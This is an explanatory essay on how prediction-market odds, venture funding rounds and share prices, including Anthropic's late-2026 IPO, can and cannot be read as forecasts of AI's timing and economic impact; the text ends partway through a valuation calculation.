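# Investment markets and betting odds as signals of AI's expected impact

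## What can a price or a betting odd tell us about the future?

A market price is what people will pay today for money they may receive later. Economists, central bankers and journalists therefore use prices to forecast things such as inflation and elections, and many now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The relevant prices include those of stakes in AI start-ups, shares in chip makers, and contracts that bettors trade on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Another signal is the yield on 30-year government bonds, which in theory depends partly on how rich lenders expect the world to become. Surveys of AI researchers and websites that combine volunteers' estimates also provide forecasts, but without anyone staking money on them.

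Prices and betting odds are at most indirect measures of how much AI will change the world, and when. What we can learn from them depends on what the buyer gets paid for, how long the money takes to come, and what it will be worth to the buyer by then. The simplest example is a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in lifetime trading volume in April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of sports contracts.

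### A contract at 40 cents

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes a stated examination before the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 40 cents. The chance of a pass is only one of the things that affect this price. If it were the only one, the price would imply a 40% chance, because a buyer would then get back 40 cents on average.

The price also depends on the size of the payoff. The rules of the bet fix the payoff at $1, but a share's payoff is uncertain, which is the main difficulty in interpreting its price. A share price of $40 is consistent with either a 40% chance of profits worth $100 a share or a 4% chance of profits worth $1,000 a share.

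For a given probability, a contract's price is lower the longer it takes to settle. A trader who buys at 40 cents cannot use that money until settlement, and could have earned interest on it elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks as the wait grows. If traders want 5% a year and the wait is two years, the factor is about 0.91, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 44%. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where "No" cost about 96 cents for months. Traders are unlikely to have thought his return had a 4% chance, since a buyer of "No" stood to earn only about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year. Kalshi pays interest on money held in its contracts and Polymarket has paid 4% on some long-dated ones, which should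 narrow the gap between price and probability.

Risk also affects prices. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are short of money, so a household may pay a lot to insure against a flood or the loss of a job even if it thinks either is very unlikely. This example comes from *Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014) gives the general rule that the price today of $1 in a given outcome equals π × M, where π is the investor's probability for that outcome and M is the value to the investor of an extra dollar in that outcome compared with a dollar today. The economist Paul Samuelson called this product a "util-prob", a blend of usefulness and probability.

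An example shows how much this can matter, leaving delay aside. Suppose traders put the chance of the AI system passing at 25%, but expect to lose their jobs if it does, which would make an extra dollar worth twice as much to them. Weighting the 25% by two and the other 75% by one gives 0.50 and 0.75. The first is 40% of the total, so the contract trades at 40 cents. If success would instead make everybody rich and an extra dollar half as useful, a price of 40 cents would mean that traders put the chance at about 57%.

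The 40% is a risk-neutral probability, meaning one read directly off a price as if a dollar were worth the same in every outcome. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) presents this as the natural way to read contracts like Polymarket's. The risk-neutral probability matches what investors believe only if the outcome does not change what money is worth to them. That is nearly true for a small bet on a football match, but it could be badly wrong for an event that might upend the labour market.

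### Whose probability is it?

Even with delay and risk out of the way, 40% may be nobody's opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, model traders who stake more the further their belief lies from the price. In their simplest case a trader buys

wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

contracts, and a negative answer means selling. Take two traders with $1,000 each, one who thinks the chance is 50% and one who thinks it is 30%. At 40 cents the first wants to buy about 417 contracts and the second wants to sell the same number, so the market clears. The price is the average of their beliefs, and neither of them holds it. If the optimist had $2,000, the price would settle at about 43 cents, because richer traders count for more.

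That result assumes that traders have a particular attitude to risk (economists call it log utility) and no reason to hedge. The economist Charles Manski had pointed out that if traders cared only about average winnings and staked everything they had, a price of 33 cents would mark the 67th percentile of beliefs, meaning two thirds of traders would think the event less likely than the price suggests. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that if traders have a more typical aversion to risk and their beliefs are spread over about ten percentage points, the price is usually within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap grows when people disagree more and when prices are close to $0 or $1. Questions about advanced AI often have both features, which is a reason to treat their prices as rougher estimates of the average belief.

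A price also differs from a count of opinions. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win. These figures are compatible because such a poll counts someone who gives Bush a 51% chance the same as someone who gives him 95%.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of Kalshi's contracts on economic data, warns that fees, stale quotes and the gap between buying and selling prices make it even harder to infer what traders expect from a price.

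### Why trust a price at all?

The case for taking prices seriously is the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from knowing it. Eugene Fama, who introduced the term in the 1960s, admitted that his definition was too general to test. In lecture slides, Franzoni (2026) gives the version that researchers test, which is that trading on the information earns no abnormal profit.

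The best argument for trusting a market price is that traders can profit by correcting its errors. If careful people could see that a 40-cent contract was worth 60 cents, they would buy it and push the price up until the bargain was gone. Campbell describes a possible example from the stock market. After companies announced their earnings, share prices used to keep drifting for some time in the direction of the news. That drift has weakened, perhaps because traders learned to exploit it.

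However, the argument depends on traders being able to act. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the 2013 economics award, which Fama shared, mentions that borrowing limits can stop clever investors from trading against a wrong price. Long delays can also stop them. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. They are a serious problem for a bet about AI in 2040, because a trader who is right may have to wait fourteen years to be paid.

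The evidence on market efficiency is hard to interpret. Robert Shiller, who shared the same prize, reasoned in 1981 that if a share price is a forecast of future dividends, it should vary less than the value of the dividends that companies go on to pay, because a forecast leaves out surprises. He found that share prices varied much more, which seemed to count against efficiency. Critics attacked his statistics, but later work by Campbell and Shiller with better methods again found too much movement. However, Shiller's test assumed that investors always discount the future at the same rate. If investors become more or less patient or nervous, prices can swing without any change in dividends or any mistake by investors.

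A researcher who says a price is wrong needs a model of the right price, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of that model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama described it in the 1970s. It comes up constantly with AI. Suppose long-term interest rates look too low for a world on the edge of an AI boom. Investors may not expect the boom. Or they may expect it, and either the researcher's model of how growth affects interest rates is wrong or bonds are mispriced. The researcher can't tell from the yield alone which explanation is correct.

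### Four meanings of "AI's impact"

People who ask what markets expect from AI may be asking about any of four things. The first is when AI will reach some capability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecast dates vary with the definition of AGI used. The second is how AI will affect economic growth. The third is how much profit AI companies will make. The fourth is how much harm AI will cause, from lost jobs up to human extinction.

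AI capabilities, company profits and economic growth may not rise together. A capable system may exist for years before employers reorganise their work around it, so the date of a capability is a poor guide to the date of a boom. An AI company may grow rich by taking customers from older firms while the economy hardly grows faster. Fierce competition could instead pass the gains to customers and leave shareholders little. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) starts from the concern that enthusiasm for AI may reflect hopes of profit that never turn into widespread prosperity. It defines transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or a threat to human survival. This definition covers both the best and worst outcomes, which suits a study of bonds because either could move long-term interest rates.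 Evidence that investors expect transformative AI is therefore not necessarily good news.

### Payoffs that nobody could spend

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2035 would trade near zero however likely people thought extinction was, because no buyer could ever collect. The same is true of every asset, since investors pay only for outcomes in which they can enjoy the payoff. Andrews and Farboodi add the opposite extreme, a world of such plenty that everyone can already have whatever they want and an extra dollar buys nothing of value. In both cases, M in Campbell's rule is zero.

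A share price that soars relative to bonds is no evidence that investors have dismissed the risk of human extinction. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years, and a share will pay either $100 or $300 on the same day with equal chances. Ignoring interest and any discount for risk, the bond is worth $100 and the share $200. If there is also a 20% chance that everyone dies first, the bond falls to $80 and the share to $160, so the share still costs twice as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about the outcomes in which money still has value.

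A disaster that people survive has the opposite effect. It leaves them poorer, so an asset that still pays out is worth a great deal to them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this to AI shares. In its model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half, but ordinary households' share shrinks so much that their own consumption falls by a quarter. AI shares do well in that outcome, so households buy them as insurance. Founders' stakes and shares in companies that have not yet listed would insure them better, but households cannot buy those, so they bid up the AI shares that they can buy. A 1% chance of such a leap in each period is enough to make AI shares roughly twice as expensive as others, relative to dividends. Adding a risk of extinction shrinks this premium, because households would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

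Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says that AI agents produced all of the paper except its preface, and concedes that another of its formal results is wrong as written, so the doubling is best taken as an illustration. But the logic behind it is older than the paper, and it means that a high price for AI shares need not reflect a high probability of any particular outcome.

### Six signals and how to judge them

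| Signal | What it pays on | Who takes part | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture rounds | A later sale or stock-market listing of the start-up | Venture funds, large technology companies, wealthy individuals | Roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Shares | Dividends and the resale price | Pension funds, hedge funds, small savers | Open-ended, though holders can sell at any time |
| Government bonds | Fixed payments, in dollars or adjusted for inflation | Central banks, insurers, pension funds, banks | Up to 30 years |
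| Real-money odds | A fixed sum if the event meets the contract's written rules | Individual bettors, trading firms | Hours to a few years |
| Forecasting platforms | Points and reputation, sometimes prizes | Volunteers, some with strong records | Weeks to decades |
| Expert surveys | Nothing that depends on being right | Researchers who accept an invitation | Often decades |

The first thing to check in any row is whether the investment or bet pays on the outcome one cares about. Somebody worried about unemployment learns little from the price of a chatbot company. The wording of questions on betting and forecasting platforms also matters, because the resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether a question counts as yes or no) may describe something narrower than the headline, such as a company announcement.

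It also matters whether informed people take part. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that real-money markets may have an advantage because, if accurate traders grow richer, the price moves towards their views. But that requires enough trading. Feldman and colleagues, who estimate probabilities from options (contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price), concede that few people trade the options that pay only in extreme outcomes. They therefore extrapolate the probabilities of those outcomes, which usually interest people most and are a large part of the question for AI.

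A share trader who spots an error in a price can correct it and profit by doing so, within the limits above, whereas a researcher who thinks the other people in a survey are wrong can only add one more answer to the average.

Finally, the usual way to check a market's record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, contracts that trade at 62 cents should pay out about 62% of the time. That example comes from *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which examines 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts and finds that calibration varies by subject. Prices on political questions are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply, while prices on short-term weather contracts are too far from 50%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* finds that a sports contract's price behaves like a probability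 in the middle of the contract's life but not in its final minutes. Some of what looks like bad forecasting is the cost of waiting for the payout. Near-certain contracts tend to look cheaper the further off their settlement is, and Gebele and Matthes remove between 48% and 88% of that tendency when they correct for the delay.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose four AI companies might each release a new model this month, and one of them does. Forecaster A gave every company 25%. Forecaster B gave 70% to the company that released a model and 10% to each of the others. A is perfectly calibrated here and has told nobody anything about which company to watch. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), picks up the difference:

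- A: (0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 4 = 0.19
- B: (0.30² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) ÷ 4 = 0.03

A lower score is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Four questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, and comparing forecasters' scores is fair only if they answered the same questions, since some are much easier than others. No one can score a forecast until its question is settled. For a probability of AGI by 2040, that may not happen until 2040, so for now its credibility depends on how well the same people or markets have forecast shorter-term questions.

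## Does money invested in AI start-ups show what experts believe?

A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, and buys stakes in young companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. Its managers hope to sell the stakes for much more when the companies list or larger firms buy them. In the first half of 2026, American start-ups raised $412.7 billion in venture deals, of which AI companies received $355.9 billion, or 86%. These figures come from the PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by the data company PitchBook and the industry's trade association.

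Large investments in AI start-ups are good evidence that investors see a chance of very large profits at a few companies, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive or what it will do to society. They don't necessarily show that well-informed people expect AI to change the world soon.

### The case for yes

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong about AI. Before a large deal, they can usually ask for revenue figures and customer contracts that outsiders don't see, and sometimes for a demonstration of unreleased products. Some investors trained as AI researchers, and a fund that backs a dozen AI companies can compare what those companies report.

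There is also evidence that some fund managers are consistently better than others. In *Private Equity Performance*, Kaplan and Schoar (2005) studied partnerships that invest in private companies and found that a firm whose fund did well tended to do well with its next one. This is unusual in finance, and we would expect it if some managers were better informed than others.

Finally, investors have shifted towards AI in good times and bad. The yearly totals in the *Venture Monitor* give these shares:

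| Period | All US venture deals ($ billion) | AI deals ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% |

AI's share of venture funding rose even while the total fell by more than half, so easy money can't be the only explanation. The dollar amounts invested in AI are a worse guide to what people believe about it. They fell by 42% between 2021 and 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Few people who followed AI became less impressed with it during that time, but interest rates went up and investors had less to spend.

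### A few very large cheques

Most of the 2026 total comes from six funding rounds. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) lists the five largest of the first quarter: $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI, $16 billion for the driverless-taxi company Waymo and $7 billion for the data company Databricks. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. The six rounds total $260 billion, or 63% of what American start-ups raised in the first half of the year.

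AI companies accounted for about 43% of deals in both 2025 and early 2026, even as their share of the money invested jumped. That jump therefore reflects the views of a few companies' backers far more than a change of mind among investors in general.

The pattern held through September. By then, AI companies had raised 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that went to American start-ups (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Worldwide, the data company CB Insights counted $698.3 billion in venture funding, including $495.5 billion for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about a third of all venture funding worldwide, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (*Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026).

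### Investing while expecting failure

Suppose a fund invests only if it expects to get back three times its money on average. (Over ten years that is a return of about 11.6% a year, which is not extravagant for a risky stake that is hard to sell.) Suppose also that a successful start-up would return 30 times the stake and a failed one nothing. The fund breaks even on its target at a probability of

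required multiple ÷ multiple if the company succeeds = 3 ÷ 30 = 10%.

A manager who thinks the company has a 10% chance of succeeding will therefore invest, even while believing it will probably fail. Twenty such bets of $5 million each cost $100 million and produce two winners on average. Each winner pays $150 million, so two winners give the fund its target of $300 million. If the bets are independent, there is still a 12% chance that all twenty fail.

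An outsider who sees only the amount invested cannot infer even the 10% chance of success, because the size of the payoff is as uncertain for a start-up investment as it is for a share. If success would pay 100 times the stake, a 3% chance is enough to justify investing.

Very large companies have less room to grow. Anthropic's $65 billion round valued it at $965 billion, so a 30-fold gain would require a value of about $29 trillion. Suppose a late investor wants an average return of 1.5 times the money and expects a success to triple it. The investor then needs a 50% chance of success if failure would wipe out the stake, or 40% if the shares would keep half their value. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) likewise finds that high entry prices leave early deals with more risk and more upside, while late deals have results that cluster closer to the middle and need exceptionally large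 sales or listings to pay off.

So a late funding round does show that its investors thought success was reasonably likely, though success for them meant a high price for their shares.

### Why the headline valuation is too high

News reports of a funding round usually give a post-money valuation, which is the price of the newest share multiplied by the company's total number of shares. This treats all shares as equally valuable, but in most start-ups they aren't, because new investors buy preferred shares, which carry protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. A typical protection is the investors' right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything.

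For example, a company with 90 million common shares might sell 10 million preferred shares at $100 each. Its post-money valuation would be 100 million × $100, or $10 billion. Everyone might agree that a buyer will later pay either $12 billion or $1 billion for the company, with equal chances. In the good case, every share gets $120. In the bad case, the preferred shareholders take the whole $1 billion, which is $100 a share, and the common shareholders get nothing. The preferred shares are therefore worth $110 on average and the common shares $60. The new investors have made a good deal at a $10 billion valuation, although they think the company is worth $6.5 billion on average.

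Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much this matters. They studied 135 American "unicorns" (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion), using the share terms in legal filings to value each class of shares separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimate of fair value, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double it. About 30% of the companies had agreed to repay their latest investors before all others, 24% had let them veto a stock-market listing at a low price, and 15% had guaranteed them a return in a listing. After adjusting for such terms, they valued 65 of the 135 companies below $1 billion.

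The "fair value" estimates come from a model, and the sample predates the current AI boom, so they don't justify simply cutting Anthropic's valuation by a third. But the *Venture Monitor* identifies other ways in which recent AI rounds look bigger than they are. Investors had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion in Anthropic's round. The post-money valuation is also usually based on the highest price paid in the round, and some investors pay less.

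Published valuations also skew high. Companies that raise money at a lower price than before often don't disclose the terms, as Ginger Chambless of the bank J.P. Morgan notes in the same report, and their old valuations stay in the databases. These old valuations can be far above resale prices. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 resell at a 59.1% discount, so a share with a headline price of $100 sells for about $41, according to Dina (2026) in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. Few companies test their valuation by going public. In the third quarter of 2026, the United States had 992 unicorns with a combined paper value of $5.7 trillion, and 18 venture-backed companies went public, according to PitchBook figures in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

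### More money, higher prices

Start-up valuations can rise because investors have learned something good about start-ups, or because funds have more cash to spend on the same companies. In *Money chasing deals?*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) tried to separate these explanations.

Gompers and Lerner found that when more money flowed into venture funds, the funds paid higher prices for new investments, even after allowing for the characteristics of the companies and the level of the stock market. But good prospects for start-ups could have caused both the inflows and the high prices. To test this, they looked at money going into leveraged buyout funds, which use debt to buy established firms. Those inflows reflect how keen investors such as pension funds are on private investments in general, and should have little to do with start-ups' prospects. When they used buyout inflows to isolate the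 part of venture inflows that start-ups' prospects did not cause, prices still rose. The effect was greatest in the states with the most venture activity, where more funds compete for each deal. The changes in valuation did not appear to be related to how well the companies eventually did.

This is probably the strongest evidence against using valuations as forecasts. If higher prices had reflected better information, the higher-priced companies should have been more successful. Research co-written by the finance professor David Robinson found a related pattern in private equity, which includes both venture and buyout funds. Years of heavy fundraising tend to be followed by years of low payouts from the funds and low stock market returns. Both studies predate the AI boom, and investors may be better informed this time, but those who think so need to provide evidence.

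### Fees, herding and fear of missing out

Venture capital managers mostly invest other people's money. They typically charge about 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any profit. On a $1 billion fund, a 2% fee is $20 million a year, whether or not the investments do well.

The profit share can make a poor bet attractive to the manager. Suppose a fund puts all of its $100 million into one company, which has a 10% chance of returning $1 billion and otherwise returns nothing. On average the fund only gets its money back. But a manager who takes 20% of profits would earn $18 million on average (10% × 20% × $900 million), because managers share in the gains but not the losses. The problem is smaller in practice because most managers put in some of their own money, and one who loses everything will struggle to raise another fund.

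Managers also have to think about raising their next fund. Kaplan and Schoar found that better performers were more likely to raise a follow-on fund and to raise a bigger one. A manager who avoids AI and misses the next Anthropic will look foolish alone, while one who loses money in a collapse of AI companies will have done so along with most competitors, which is easier to explain to clients. It can therefore make sense for a manager with real doubts about AI to invest in it anyway.

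Two fund managers describe these pressures in an interview in the *Venture Monitor*. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures says that funds with "heat" raise money very quickly, while others struggle even when their paper returns are solid. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures calls the fear of missing out "a weakness in this market". The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026) reports that during that year's record fundraising, investors were also advising start-ups to build up cash in case AI went bust. That advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money expressed confidence, but it fits well with the break-even arithmetic, in which an investor can take the risk of a crash seriously and still want a stake in case it doesn't come.

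### How good are investors at picking winners?

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a start-up's success from its founder's career, and compared them with investors. A company counted as a success if a buyer or the stock market valued it at more than $500 million, or if it raised more than that amount. Most of the companies in the data began in the United States between 2010 and 2018.

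By that standard, 1.9% of start-ups succeed. The rate was 3.2% for start-ups backed by Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many very young companies, and 5.6% for those backed by the leading venture firms. The leading firms therefore did about three times as well as chance, but about 94% of the companies they backed at this stage still fell short.

Even the threefold advantage may overstate these firms' foresight. Founders want famous investors, so these firms can choose from better companies, and their name and advice help the companies afterwards. *Private Equity Performance* also cites evidence that better venture firms negotiate lower prices with start-ups, which would raise their returns even if they were no better at forecasting. Because raising $500 million counts as success, enthusiastic investors can also make their own predictions come true by funding a company. OpenAI and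 xAI would have counted as successes when they received their funding, whether or not they were profitable.

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, picked successful founders 3.2 times as often as chance from anonymised career histories alone, compared with 2.9 times for the leading firms. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, so it is weak evidence that meetings and private data add little. They had raised the success rate in their test set to 9%, and a multiple measured there may not hold at the original 1.9%. Real investors also choose only among the deals that they hear about and can get into.

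Kaplan and Schoar found that the average fund, after fees, did about as well as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Some investors consistently do better, which is a reason to pay more attention to them than to others. They have shown that they can find and buy into good companies, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to predicting a technology's progress or its effects on society.

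### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the largest investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. The backers of OpenAI's $122 billion round included Amazon and Nvidia, according to RushPRNews' *Press Release Analysis* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia designs AI chips, so both could expect some of their investment to return as sales, an arrangement known as circular financing.

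A deal that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 shows how the money can move:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia to provide that capacity.

The two investments, if made in full, would cover half of Anthropic's $30 billion bill. Microsoft gets back more than its $5 billion as revenue, and some of Anthropic's spending goes to Nvidia for chips.

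An investment is a weaker signal of belief when the money returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 in a customer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $25 to make. The chip maker has its $100 back, has spent $25 on production and owns shares priced at $100 in the funding round. If it could not have sold those chips to anyone else, it profits as long as the shares are worth more than $25. An ordinary investor who paid $100 in the same round would need them to be worth more than $100.

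The argument is weaker when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $100 in cash for the same chips, the chip maker has given up $100 for its stake, as any other investor would. How much to discount a supplier's investment as evidence therefore depends on whether other buyers are waiting, and in a shortage the discount may be small. Either way, the supplier's sales and the customer's valuation are no longer independent evidence, because the same money supports both.

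### Insiders and believers

Venture managers are experts in companies and deals, and many of the other investors in recent rounds are further from the research. Figures for 2025 from the trade association NVCA (2026) show that a growing share of venture money comes from hedge funds, government-owned investment funds and large corporations. People who build AI systems know more about the next model than any of these investors, so it would be more useful to know what founders and employees do with their own shares.

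Employees' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Most received their shares as pay rather than choosing them as an investment. Someone whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to sell some shares even if she expects the price to double. Keeping shares is just as ambiguous, because staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges it, and may face a large tax bill if they do. A stock market listing such as Anthropic's eventually makes selling easier.

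In the most informative case, employees sold less stock than they were allowed to. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, although OpenAI had authorised sales of up to about $10.3 billion. The gap may mean that many staff expected the price to rise, and if so they were right, since OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion within months. Yet $6.6 billion is also a lot of stock for well-informed people to sell. We can't tell from either figure whether they were thinking about AGI or about the next funding round.

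An investor who expects AGI soon could even have a reason to sell, because a payoff after extinction or in a world of plenty would be worth little to them. That sale would look the same as one by someone who thinks AI is a bubble.

Some investors have said publicly what they expect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and then started an investment fund of the same name. He stated his belief before starting the fund, so we don't have to infer it from his trades. The fund shows that he acts on what he says and that some wealthy people agree with him, or at least want a stake in case he is right. It adds little evidence that he is right, since people who expect AGI soon are the ones who would start such a fund. Good returns wouldn't prove him right either, because the AI-related shares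 such a fund owns can rise for years without AGI.

### From a funding round to a date for AGI

Suppose we somehow learned that an investor gives an AI company exactly a 10% chance of success over ten years. We would still need to know how success depends on AGI. If the investor thinks the company succeeds half the time with AGI and 5% of the time without it, then the chance of AGI in that period, q, must satisfy

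0.50 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.10,

which gives about 11%. If the company's chances are instead 12% with AGI and 9% without it, the answer is 33%. And if AGI makes no difference to the company, because it sells bookkeeping software or because competitors would capture the gains, then any value of q fits.

Investors' time horizons don't show when they expect AGI either. *VCBench* reports that start-ups typically take 8 to 12 years to reach a listing, a sale or a very large funding round, so an early investor needs the company to be worth a lot by the mid-2030s, with or without AGI. A late investor may be looking only a few months ahead. Anthropic raised money in early 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion before counting the new cash, and three months later at $900 billion on the same basis. Someone who bought in the earlier round had more than doubled their money on paper by the later one, and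 needed only to guess correctly what the next buyer would pay, whatever they believed about AGI.

Funding rounds are even weaker evidence of AI's social effects. An investor profits whether an AI company's service replaces workers or makes them more productive and better paid, as long as customers pay for it. Harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders lowers the value of the investor's stake only if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

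A large funding round should change a forecast of AI progress in one respect. AI companies raise these sums mainly to pay for computing power and staff, so a company that has just raised $65 billion can afford bigger training runs and more experiments. If more computing power continues to produce better models, the money brings advanced AI closer, even if every investor was only afraid of missing out.

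## What do the share prices of AI companies forecast?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price is a rough forecast of those profits. That forecast is a poor guide to AI's effect on the world if competition passes most of the gains to customers.

### Who keeps the gains?

Suppose an AI assistant saves a law firm $1,000 a month and costs its seller $100 a month to run. A seller with no rivals could charge $900 and make $800 in profit. If three companies sell equally good assistants, they will undercut each other until the price is just above $100, and the law firm will keep nearly $900 of the saving. The effect on legal work is the same in both cases, but the sellers' shares are worth a lot only in the first.

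*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated how much of the value of innovations goes to the innovators. When an innovation cuts costs, either profits rise or customers pay less, so Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings, and judged that competition reduced their advantage by about a fifth each year. Because the public keeps benefiting long after that advantage has gone, innovators ended up with about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

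Dividing an AI company's market value by 2.2% does not give a reliable estimate of AI's value to society. The figure is an average over all innovations, including ideas that nobody could patent or keep secret, and the data end before Google and Facebook came to dominate their markets. It also covers only profits above the normal return on capital, whereas share prices include the normal return too. The estimate is also very sensitive to the percentage used. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, it is $68 trillion if innovators keep 2.2% of the value they create, but $15 trillion if they keep 10%. Still, if AI developers keep a share close to the small one that past innovators kept, modest share prices would be compatible with an enormous effect on society.

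### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, is a good case for studying what a share price implies because it does little except build and sell AI models. SpaceX, which listed in June, also develops AI but launches rockets as well. Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint.

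A company must publish a prospectus describing its finances before it can sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. By the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

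Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that roughly $94.3 billion of that loss involved no cash. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase in what a company owes as a loss. Most of the net loss therefore resulted from investors' growing optimism. The operating loss, which excludes these items, was $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter.

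The blogger TheZvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is already profitable in the ways that matter. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and in June it still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The later third-quarter figures weaken his case, since computing costs rose faster than revenue and Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss again in the third.

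The largest uncertainty is about future costs. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion under purchase contracts and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or 87% of revenue if sales stayed at October's rate. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $450 billion falls due by 2030. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, two of its largest shareholders.

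### Working backwards from $97.17

News reports in the same week valued Anthropic at between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion, partly because they counted different shares. The share counts here come from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026).

| Shares counted | Number (billion) | Value at $83 ($ trillion) | Value at $97.17 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
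| Issued shares | 13.20 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Plus staff options and shares that staff will receive if they stay | 16.04 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Plus shares set aside for future grants ("fully diluted") | 18.09 | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The calculation below uses the middle row because staff already have a claim to those options and shares, so they will take part of any future profit. The shares set aside for future grants will pay for work not yet done, so it makes more sense to treat them as a future cost.

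1. At $97.17 a share, the company is worth $1.56 trillion.
2. Suppose buyers want a return of 10% a year and get no dividends for five years. Anthropic must then be worth 1.56 × 1.10⁵ = $2.51 trillion in late 2031.
3. Suppose investors in 2031 will pay 25 times a year's profit. Profit must then be $2.51 trillion ÷ 25, or about $100 billion a year.
4. If Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs revenue of $100 billion ÷ 0.25 = $400 billion a year.

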